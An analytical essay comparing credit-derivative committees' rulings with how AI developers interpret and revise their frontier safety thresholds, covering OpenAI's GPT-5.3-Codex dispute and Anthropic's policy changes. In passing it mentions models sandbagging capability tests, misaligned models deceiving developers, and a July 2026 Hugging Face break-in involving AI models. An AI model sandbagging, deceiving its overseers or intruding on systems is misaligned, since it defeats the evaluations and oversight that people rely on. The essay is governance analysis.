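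That probability is too high for the panel to clear the model. If the tests would have found the capability 90% of the time, the probability that the model has it falls to about 2.4%, and the panel can clear it. A developer that has to prove its model is below the threshold therefore gains from thorough testing, whereas it would gain from weak testing if outsiders had to prove that the model had crossed the threshold. But someone other than the developer would need to judge whether the tests catch 90% of cases, and that figure would be very hard to defend if the model might be sandbagging.

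### Who should set the costs

The developer knows more than anyone else about *c*, which includes computing, staff time and lost sales. Most of *h* would fall on people outside the company, so the developer has a reason to exaggerate *c* and play down *h*. The public also bears part of *c* when needless safeguards delay a useful model or block legitimate researchers.

The probability of a crossing at which the panel should act depends heavily on *h*. Suppose needless safeguards would cost $50 million, and a missed crossing would carry a one in 1,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster. Then *h* is $200 million, and the panel should act if the probability of a crossing is above 20%. If the chance of disaster is instead one in 100, *h* is $2 billion and the panel should act above about 2.4%. Nobody can measure the chance of disaster precisely, so whoever chooses the estimate largely decides how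 cautious the rulings will be.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing thresholds for cyberattacks relied only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with weak links to real-world evidence. It proposed using Bayesian networks, which combine different kinds of evidence into probabilities and update them as more arrives. These could help a panel estimate both *p* and the chance of disaster, but not decide how much a death should count against a delayed product. The paper also noted that there was no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds, and that governments, companies, academics and civil society still needed to contribute to one.

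It would be sensible for developers to submit evidence about *c*, which auditors could check, and for a publicly accountable body to set *h*. Only the ratio between the two matters, so the body could publish a single number for each kind of threat. It should do so before anyone tests the model, because after the results are in, everyone will know which number gives the ruling they want.

The standard should also vary with the response. A panel might require extra monitoring at a probability of 2% but a halt to development only at 20%, because monitoring is a fairly small burden and a halt is a much larger one. OpenAI's first response to its doubts about Astra, which combined monitoring with a partial pause, was a step in this direction.

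## Ambiguity in the written criteria

People can agree on the facts of a case, and on how sure they need to be, and still disagree about what the written criteria mean. Some of the credit committees' best-known rulings depended on the meaning of a single phrase in the definitions. AI companies' thresholds are newer and more loosely worded than those definitions, and each company interprets its own.

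### How a committee reads the definitions

A determinations committee starts with the words of the contract but does not have to read them literally. Linklaters' 2024 review for ISDA describes the method under English law. Members read each provision in light of the definitions as a whole and of background that users would generally know, such as market practice. If the words allow two meanings, members test each against the rest of the contract and its commercial consequences, and can choose the one that makes better business sense.

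They can't ask what the people who drafted the definitions privately intended, and they can't use business sense to override clear words. New York law is similar. *Collender v. Dinsmore* (1873) held that custom can explain a contract or fill a gap in it, but never contradict it.

Linklaters thought it would be a mistake to let committees also weigh "market expectations" or "how the product is supposed to work". A committee could then read the definitions differently from how an informed reader might. Traders could not predict its rulings, and the committee would struggle to justify them.

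A few of the people Linklaters consulted complained that committee members, who are now always lawyers, had become "legalistic" and had lost sight of what a CDS is for. Most disagreed, but the complaint still deserves a full answer. Investors buy protection to cover losses on debt. If a borrower's creditors lose half their money and the swap pays nothing because the loss took a form the contract doesn't list, the hedge has failed. ISDA said in its early Q&A on the committees that quick decisions give traders certainty about "whether they have a hedge or not", but that certainty is of little help to an investor whose hedge has failed.

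Linklaters replied that a CDS was never meant to cover every loss. It pays if specific tests are met, and a company that everyone expects to go bankrupt next month is not yet bankrupt. If the tests are poor, Linklaters argued, the industry should rewrite them for future contracts. This seems broadly right, because sellers set their prices based on the written tests. A vaguer standard would also make it easier for a committee member to justify voting for its own profit. But the rewrite would come too late to help the buyers whose hedges exposed the problem.

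### Greece: an exchange that bound nobody, then everybody

In February 2012, Greece asked the private holders of its bonds to give up €53.50 of every €100 of face value. For each €100, they would receive mainly €31.50 of new Greek bonds and €15 of notes from the eurozone's rescue fund.

The standard definition of a restructuring covered cuts like this only if they happened "in a form that binds all holders" of the debt. The condition exists because, if a deal binds only the investors who accept it, anyone who refuses keeps the old bond and the right to full payment.

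On 23 February, the Greek parliament passed a law that could make the exchange compulsory for bonds under Greek law. If holders of at least half the face value took part in a vote, and two-thirds of the value voting agreed, the terms would bind all holders, including those who voted against.

The committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa ruled on 1 March, before any such vote had taken effect. It had two questions to answer:

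- Had Greece subordinated private bondholders to the European Central Bank? The central bank had swapped its own Greek bonds for new ones that the exchange did not touch, so it would escape the losses. But the definitions required a contractual or similar arrangement that ranked one debt behind another, and the committee found that the facts did not fit.
- Had Greece already reached an agreement with private bondholders that amounted to a restructuring? The committee had received no evidence of an agreement that met the definition.

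It answered no to both questions, unanimously. It added that events were still moving and that anyone eligible could ask again.

On 9 March, Greece announced that holders of about 86% of its Greek-law bonds had accepted the exchange, and that it would use the new law to impose the terms on the rest. The committee ruled the same day, again unanimously, that a restructuring had occurred. Every holder of those bonds had now lost part of the right to payment, whether or not they had agreed.

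The condition about binding everyone was clear, and it made commercial sense because an investor who can refuse an exchange and still get paid has not suffered a default. Greece later paid in full some investors who held foreign-law bonds and had refused the exchange. The first ruling still looked perverse to anyone who thought of a CDS as insurance against losing money on Greece, because bondholders faced much the same loss on both dates.

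The swap buyers' payout depended on a choice by Greece. If nearly everyone had accepted the exchange under pressure, and Greece had not forced the few holdouts to join, a bank that felt obliged to accept could have lost more than half the face value of its bonds and received nothing from its swaps. The text-first method gave defensible answers on both dates, but it did not guarantee that swaps would cover buyers' losses.

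### Credit Suisse: the wrong kind of bond

On 19 March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over its failing rival Credit Suisse. As part of the rescue, the Swiss regulator ordered Credit Suisse to write down to zero about 16 billion Swiss francs of additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a risky type of debt that absorbs losses when a bank gets into trouble.

In May, the committee considered whether this was a governmental intervention. It looked like one, but the committee answered no because of the kind of debt involved. For contracts on banks, the 2014 definitions ignore interventions that affect only debt ranking below the kind that the contract covers:

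| Type of contract | Losses that do not count |
|---|---|
| On senior debt | Losses on any subordinated debt |
| On subordinated debt | Losses on debt that ranks lower still |

The AT1 bonds ranked below the subordinated bond used as the contracts' benchmark, so the write-off did not count as a credit event even for buyers of protection on the bank's subordinated debt.

The other question was whether Credit Suisse Group had suffered a bankruptcy credit event. The definition does not require a court filing, but the committee still did not find a bankruptcy. One would have been hard to establish, because emergency lending and the takeover kept the bank paying its other creditors. Credit Suisse might well have collapsed without the rescue, but a collapse that the authorities prevented does not count as a credit event.

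The ruling on the AT1 bonds was more faithful to the purpose of the contract than it first appears. The contract was meant to protect holders of ordinary subordinated bonds, and those bonds survived. A buyer who used it to hedge AT1 bonds had bought cover for a different risk. But a reader would not guess this from the phrase "governmental intervention", because the answer lay in an exclusion several definitions away. This is a good reason to have rulings made by people who read the whole document.

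### AI criteria that need judgment

AI companies' criteria have far fewer layers and depend much more on ordinary adjectives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 points. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and the promised responses were often qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate". The scores are themselves judgments, but such language makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its word.

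Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set several companies' thresholds side by side. These extracts come from that comparison and from OpenAI's framework:

| Threshold | Extract | Terms that need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help", "basic" |
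| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | "damages far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "far beyond" |
| OpenAI, High, biology | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | "reasonably hardened targets" | "reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | "many", "hardened", "critical" |
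| OpenAI, High, AI self-improvement | "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | "highly performant" |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | "sufficient", "high impact" |

Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a working weapon from 0.1% to 0.5%. That increase sounds significant when described as fivefold, but might not when described as 0.4 percentage points. The criteria also need a baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's doesn't name a baseline, so a reader can't tell whether to count help that is also available from a search engine or a competitor's model.

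Anthropic has admitted that the wording of its thresholds causes problems. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quoted, it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the threshold for known weapons. It also wrote that the threshold for novel weapons, as written, would cover Opus 4.7 and "many models already", since these models give significant help to people working on such weapons. It said that this "very literal reading of the current language" did not match the risks the policy was about, and ruled that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. It added that it would probably revise the wording.

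A credit committee could favor purpose over literal meaning in this way, but only if the wording allowed both readings. "Significantly help" is probably loose enough. Anthropic's reading is sensible, because a threshold that any competent research assistant would cross is not much use. But Anthropic chose between the readings itself, and it would have had to act on the stricter one.

Whether a company needs to test a model at all depends on similar wording. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 2026 update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, asked about new evaluations,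 Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. The word "material" gives little guidance if a rise from 31% to 85% might not qualify.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first coding model at the High level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of skipping a safeguard that its framework required, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). SB 53, a California law that had just come into force, requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so the meaning of a sentence in OpenAI's framework had become a legal question.

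The missing safeguards were protections against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives its developers or works against them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said in a note that the company had recently realised its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High cyber model needed these protections. The "intended meaning" was that they were necessary only when the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, which OpenAI believed this model lacked.

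Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, whose article gives the Midas Project's side, adds that Mowshowitz and another commentator, Steven Adler, reached the same view.

Nobody ruled on the dispute, but the credit committees' method gives a reasonable idea of how a ruling might have gone. OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, has a table listing the safeguards for each threshold. The entry for High cyber models favours the critics, because it requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy.

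The context gives OpenAI's reading some support. The next column, on the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent, describes a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls as dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A separate table requires a safeguards report on misalignment for a model with long-range autonomy and a High capability. That entry might seem pointless if High cyber models needed these safeguards even without long-range autonomy.

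The entry would still matter, though, for a biology model that gained long-range autonomy, because the safeguards listed for High in biology do not include protections against misalignment. The framework also gives lack of autonomy as one argument a company can make for why a misaligned model could not do serious harm. This suggests that OpenAI should have made the argument in a safeguards report, where its Safety Advisory Group would assess it, rather than treating it as a reason no report was needed. On balance the critics seem to have the better reading, though a committee might not have been unanimous.

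A credit committee ignores the drafters' private intentions because everyone else relied on the published words. The same reason applies here, so OpenAI's intentions would not have counted.

OpenAI's reading also required it to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy" and that a US government testing body had seen the model keep making progress over tens of hours of analysis. This does not prove that the model could have run a damaging operation by itself. But OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, and as lacking autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of it. Applying the first standard to both questions might well have triggered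 the safeguards.

OpenAI was monitoring the model's internal use after the fact, and accepted that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report.

The only official response Nolan reported came from the California Attorney General's office, which said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding seems to have followed. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues noted that it remains legally unclear what counts as one. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its separate framework on legal duties, including California's, so the next such dispute may be about that framework instead.

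### "Of all severity levels"

A few months later, critics and OpenAI disagreed over another phrase in the same framework. The dispute concerned the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several safety experts thought the break-in met the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that it did on a plain reading of the framework.

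But Johnston also saw a reading under which the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough for Critical. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which might mean it has to demonstrate the worst kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The other route, a new attack strategy against a hardened target with only a broad goal to go on, has no severity requirement, but it would have raised the question of whether Hugging Face was "hardened".

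OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. In its account of the incident, OpenAI said it would take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee under the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, OpenAI confirmed that Sol was High and said Astra had not been involved in the break-in. It did not say which words of the threshold the unreleased model did not meet.

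When OpenAI ruled in September that Astra was Critical, it described the threshold in plainer language, as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The paraphrase omitted the phrase about severity levels. This erred on the side of caution, because it made it easier to find that Astra had crossed the threshold. But a judge who can drop an inconvenient condition could also add one in a later case. A credit committee that ignored half a clause would at least have to face the traders who lost money as a result.

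According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework's text dates from 2023, when models were nowhere near its upper thresholds. Some of the vagueness was probably unavoidable, because it is hard to describe an ability precisely before any model has it.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Even a vague threshold gives outsiders something to argue about. Anterola and colleagues compared two models from April 2026 to show what happens when one company has a cyber threshold and another does not. In a test, both models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI treated its model as High and applied the matching safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required nothing in response.

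OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and Mythos Preview found a real vulnerability by itself. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy named cyberattacks as a possible danger, but said that the threshold and the safeguards "are not clear at present". The February 2026 rewrite then dropped the category.

According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI applied its High safeguards and launched its Trusted Access program, which gives vetted users more cyber help, in February. Both were already in place for GPT-5.5, so Anterola and colleagues are mistaken in describing them as responses to that model's results.

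The test also doesn't show that Mythos Preview was much stronger than GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts per model, the 95% confidence intervals overlap a lot, running from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. Both models completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and an earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview had recorded three complete attacks in ten attempts. It is safer to say that the models had broadly similar abilities, and the argument depends only on that similarity.

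Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mainly for defensive work, although its policy did not require this. The restriction may have protected the public as well as a formal threshold would have. But a company can quietly reverse a voluntary decision, and nobody could have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise if it had released the model to everyone.

### Precise tests and broad descriptions

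Vague wording can be replaced with a number. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once it can complete the 32-step attack at all, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed in advance. Outsiders could check the result, and every company would face the same rule.

A precise test would also be less susceptible to pressure. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as saying it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but such pressure affects how people interpret "significantly" more than how they count completed attacks.

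The difficulty is that a precise test can miss the danger. Suppose a model completes the attack with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 attempts | Chance of no success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | Below 0.01% |

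A 5% success rate would be enough for an attacker who can run a model hundreds of times, yet a test of ten attempts would more often than not produce no successes. The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep the result from depending on one lucky run. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the extra condition changes nothing. That may be acceptable, since a rule meant to catch danger should probably react to one success.

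Whether a model passes this test also depends on how much computing it can use. Models did better the more they used, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails at 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process) might succeed at a billion. A fixed limit makes results comparable, but attackers can exceed it.

The proposed rule is precise, but it would have missed GPT-5.3-Codex, which completed none of its ten attempts at the 32-step attack. OpenAI flagged the model using a broad description backed by three other tests. The model passed all three, completing 80% of one set of simulated attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing these tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, because they left out active defenders and the complexity of real networks. It still could not rule out that the model was High, so it treated it as High.

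Even when a limit is numerical, people can still dispute which models it covers. Another of xAI's limits from August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, the company released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. The limit would have ruled it out at 51%, although the practical difference is small.

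The credit market uses both precise tests and broad descriptions. Failure to pay is close to a precise test, with a minimum amount and a grace period. Restructuring is a broader description, and contracts on governments include it because a borrower can hurt its creditors without missing a payment. AI thresholds could work the same way. A model that passed a fixed test would count as having crossed the threshold, with no discussion. If it failed, a panel could still rule that it fitted the broad description. This would produce some false alarms, but they are less harmful here than missed crossings.

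Broad descriptions also become more precise if someone keeps ruling on them and publishing the reasons. Linklaters noted that credit committees are not bound by their earlier decisions but tend to follow them, which makes later ones easier to predict. After ten reasoned rulings on "significantly help", developers would have a fair idea of what it meant. This only works if the wording stays the same long enough, and AI companies often revise theirs.

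A panel would still need a rule for wording that remains ambiguous. Courts sometimes read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. That would make little sense for a CDS, because the industry drafts the definitions together and the same firm may be a buyer one year and a seller the next. It would suit AI frameworks much better, because the company writes the promise, could have made it clearer, and benefits if it is ambiguous. Under this rule, OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous would have settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute against it.

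Companies might respond to a strict rule about ambiguity by promising less. A framework full of phrases like "may consider" is quite hard to violate, so the rule would have to come with minimum requirements for what a framework promises.

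## Engineered triggers and rules changed during a case

A clearly worded trigger can fail, even with honest judges, if somebody arranges the event it describes or rewrites the rule when it is about to apply. In the credit market, investors have offered companies cheap loans in return for deliberately missing a payment, and ISDA eventually changed the contract to discourage this. AI developers would rather avoid a ruling that a threshold was crossed than arrange one, but they write their own rules and have often changed them close to a ruling.

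### Codere: paid to pay late

In 2013, the Spanish gambling company Codere was struggling to repay its debts. GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought protection on Codere through credit default swaps. It had also taken over a loan of roughly €100 million that Codere needed to renew. GSO offered to renew the loan if Codere paid the interest on one of its bonds late.

Codere agreed, let the grace period run out, and paid the interest a couple of days later. Under the definitions, this was a failure to pay regardless of the borrower's reason, so the swaps paid out. GSO reportedly made about €11 million on them. Codere got its loan and the bondholders got their interest slightly late, so the cost fell on the firms that had sold protection.

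The sellers had less to complain about than it first seems, because the company they had sold protection on was likely to default anyway. Its bondholders eventually took over nearly all of it. GSO mainly chose the date of the default, though the date matters a lot when a contract might otherwise expire first.

### Hovnanian: a missed payment to itself

The American homebuilder Hovnanian was in better shape and had the money to pay its debts. GSO had bought protection on it too, and in December 2017 the two agreed a more elaborate deal:

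1. GSO would refinance some of Hovnanian's debt more cheaply than other lenders would.
2. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's own 8% bonds.
3. Hovnanian would skip the interest on those bonds on 1 May 2018.
4. Hovnanian would issue new bonds that paid only 5% interest and did not mature until 2040. These would trade far below face value, which would lower the auction price and raise the swap payout.

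The size of the subsidiary's holding was no accident. The bonds paid interest twice a year, so the missed payment would be:

$26 million × 8% ÷ 2 = $1.04 million

A missed payment had to be at least $1 million to count as a failure to pay. The money was owed to Hovnanian's own subsidiary, so no outside creditor would go unpaid.

A deal like this can benefit both the lender and the borrower because the sellers of protection fund it. Suppose an investor holds $100 million of protection and the auction price would be 50%. A credit event would pay the investor $50 million, so the investor could lose $20 million on a loan to the company and still gain $30 million overall.

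Solus, a hedge fund that had sold protection on Hovnanian, sued GSO and the company in January 2018, alleging market manipulation among other things. The judge refused to block the deal, because money could compensate Solus if it later won. In April, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US derivatives regulator, warned that manufactured credit events "may constitute market manipulation". Hovnanian still skipped the payment a week later.

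GSO and Solus settled on 30 May, so no court decided whether the plan had been illegal. Hovnanian paid the interest just before the grace period ended, which avoided a credit event, and it kept its cheap financing.

### The 2019 amendment and its gaps

In June 2019, the heads of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority jointly warned that such strategies could damage confidence in credit derivatives. ISDA published its amendment the following month. Under the new terms, a missed payment does not count as a failure to pay if it neither results from nor causes a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. The amendment also limited how much bonds issued well below face value could increase the payout. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Rules* (2025), a log of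 changes to the committees' procedures, records a matching amendment on 27 January 2020.

The test seems well suited to Hovnanian, which could afford to pay and would not have been weakened by skipping interest it owed to itself. It is much less clear that the test would have stopped Codere. A committee could reasonably find that Codere's late payment resulted from its financial trouble, since a healthy company would not have needed GSO's loan. The amendment also makes failure to pay less precise, because committees that used to check an amount and a date may now have to decide what caused a missed payment.

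Other strategies fall outside the amendment because they do not involve a fake missed payment. In 2018, the newspaper publisher McClatchy proposed a refinancing with the hedge fund Chatham that would have moved its debt to a subsidiary. The parent would then have had no debt to default on, which would have hurt buyers of protection on it and helped sellers, reportedly including Chatham.

An investor can also cause a genuine default. In 2019, the hedge fund Aurelius, which owned bonds in the telecoms company Windstream, persuaded a court that a 2015 property deal had breached the bonds' terms. Windstream filed for bankruptcy ten days later. Many traders believed that Aurelius had bought protection and would gain more from the default than it lost on its bonds. The amendment would not have helped the sellers of protection, because bankruptcy is a different credit event from the one it changed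 and the company's distress was real.

### Arranging for a threshold not to be crossed

An AI developer has the opposite incentive, since crossing a threshold is expensive. The likely abuse is keeping a dangerous model formally below the threshold, or outside the rule altogether. The developer might test the model weakly, or describe it as a type of product that the rule does not cover.

The company might also keep the model internal. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal-only model called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. There are several innocent reasons not to release such a model, and Anthropic assessed its risks in the report. But a framework that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

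Under the 2019 amendment, the ruling depends on the borrower's actual financial condition rather than on what the borrower and investor intended, which would be hard to prove. A panel on AI thresholds could similarly ignore any step that changes a model's formal status without making it less dangerous. It should count removing information about pathogens from the training data, which might reduce the danger, but not splitting a dangerous ability between two models that customers can use together.

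### Who may change the credit committees' rules

Until July 2025, the determinations committees could amend their own procedures, and the log lists about 20 sets of changes after the original rules of March 2009. From December 2009 the process included a comment period, but a supermajority of the committees could waive it. The same people could therefore rule on a case and change the procedure for deciding it.

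ISDA's *Charter for the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee* (2025) gave the new Governance Committee the power to amend the rules but barred it from discussing or acting on any pending question. Under the charter, a firm's member on the Governance Committee should not also be its main representative on a determinations committee or, at a bank, report to that representative.

Many of the same firms sit on the determinations committees and the Governance Committee. Every firm on a determinations committee has a right to a seat on the Governance Committee, and under the charter, those seats should go to senior commercial people, including traders. A bank can therefore have a lawyer voting on cases and a trader voting on the rules for future cases. Members must withdraw if they have a conflict of interest that would impair their objectivity, but under the charter it is mostly up to them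 to disclose it.

An amendment needs at least 30 days of public comment and then two-thirds support within each group of members. The thresholds are lower than they sound, because the charter rounds the number of votes down:

| Group | Original members | Votes needed if all attend | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment firms | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
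| Dealers | 10 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Infrastructure firms | 3 | 2 | None set | Depends on attendance |

Three votes out of five is only 60%, and two out of four is half. But separate votes give each group some protection, because the ten dealers cannot simply outvote the five investment firms.

The most useful rule for AI is that when an amendment takes effect, the old rules still apply to any question that already meets the conditions for a determinations committee to consider it. This covers any amendment that affects the case, whether its supporters call it a clarification or a reform.

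An amended procedure can apply to an event that happened before the amendment took effect, if the request for a ruling came afterwards. Suppose a borrower misses a payment on 1 March, an amendment takes effect on 10 March, and a trader asks for a ruling on 12 March. The new procedure would apply. The comment period makes this less of a problem, because a trader who saw the amendment coming could ask before it took effect.

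The Governance Committee also has no authority over the definitions of credit events. ISDA publishes those, and changing them for existing contracts requires the parties' agreement. The committee can change the procedures for asking a question or for a panel's vote, but it cannot decide that a missed payment no longer counts as a credit event. AI companies, by contrast, change the definitions of their capability thresholds themselves.

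### Changes to Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic provides the best evidence on how AI frameworks change, mainly because it publishes more about its changes than most companies do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every version, usually with reasons. Several changes took effect close to a ruling:

| Date | Change | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of attacker that ASL-3 security must stop | Claude Opus 4 released with ASL-3 safeguards eight days later |
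| 24 February 2026 | Promise to pause replaced | Two weeks after Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out its AI research threshold |
| 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified | Claude Mythos Preview ruled below it that month |
| 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised | Mythos 5 ruled below it in June |
| 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again | One week before the date covered by the August Risk Report |

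The May 2025 change concerned safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the main weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft by one of a few employees. This is a fairly good argument, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic would have met the old standard when it released the model on 22 May.

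The February policy described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic said readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 it changed the policy to specify the rate of progress. If it had chosen productivity, Mythos Preview would very likely have crossed the threshold that month, given Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold rise in productivity.

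There is a large gap between these two readings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the difference. AI progress depends on computing power as well as better software, so to double overall progress without extra computing power, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the required increase in labour is the square of the increase in software progress:

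2² = 4 and 3² = 9

Researchers would therefore need to be four to nine times as productive, not twice. If these rough assumptions hold, Anthropic chose a much higher threshold. This was probably the more sensible meaning, since the danger comes from faster progress, but the choice would have been easier to trust if Anthropic had made it before it had a model that the choice affected.

### A threshold that only covers acceleration

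AI tools might make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, while other factors slow it down. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed constant or slowed.

In its policy, a baseline year's progress might make AI training nine times as effective, counting both better algorithms and more computing power. Progress at double the rate would fit two such years into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Suppose that growth in computing power slows, so that a year without AI tools would bring only a threefold improvement. If AI tools restore the ninefold improvement, they have doubled the rate of progress, because 3 × 3 = 9. But progress is no faster than in the baseline year, so the July wording would not count this doubling.

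Anthropic's reason was that the threshold was meant to catch the start of AI systems rapidly improving their successors, and steady progress might not accelerate. That seems reasonable, though outsiders should arguably already worry when a company's research depends that heavily on AI.

The wording changed just before a close case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that their risk of catastrophe was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, while most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "no". With a result this close to two, a small change in the definition could reverse the ruling.

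The revisions did not, however, prevent the positive ruling in November, which relied on wording that lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed progress. Anthropic has also been open about the revisions, and gave both reworded thresholds their own sections in the August Risk Report. A company determined to avoid a crossing would probably have drafted the rule differently.

### Badly drawn thresholds and rivals

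Some early thresholds deserved to change. In October 2024, Anthropic revised its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching it would prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought those abilities required ASL-3 safeguards. It also stopped naming its tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold required. In May 2026, it changed its threshold for novel weapons after admitting that the old one, read literally, covered many existing models.

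Mowshowitz accepted that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise nobody could safely write strict ones. But he thought they should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a case is pending, and should sometimes keep following a rule they have come to think is wrong. He also worried that the new weapons threshold covered only whether a model could replace scarce human experts, which might miss other routes to a weapon.

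Anthropic gave a different justification for the February 2026 rewrite, which replaced the promise to pause. It separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

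Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, put the point more bluntly to *TIME*, saying competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher recalled that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Gallagher partly agreed with Anthropic's diagnosis, arguing that its old policy failed because it bound only one company. But Gallagher concluded that the law should set minimum standards for everyone.

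The argument about rivals is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause. Anyone relying on that promise presumably thought the company had already taken competition into account. When Anthropic ruled in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, the promise was no longer in force. Later that month, it voluntarily paused general releases of new advanced models.

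### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept narrower promises about delaying its most capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers what may be the most likely case, where several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. Anthropic said it would still strongly consider pausing in other situations.

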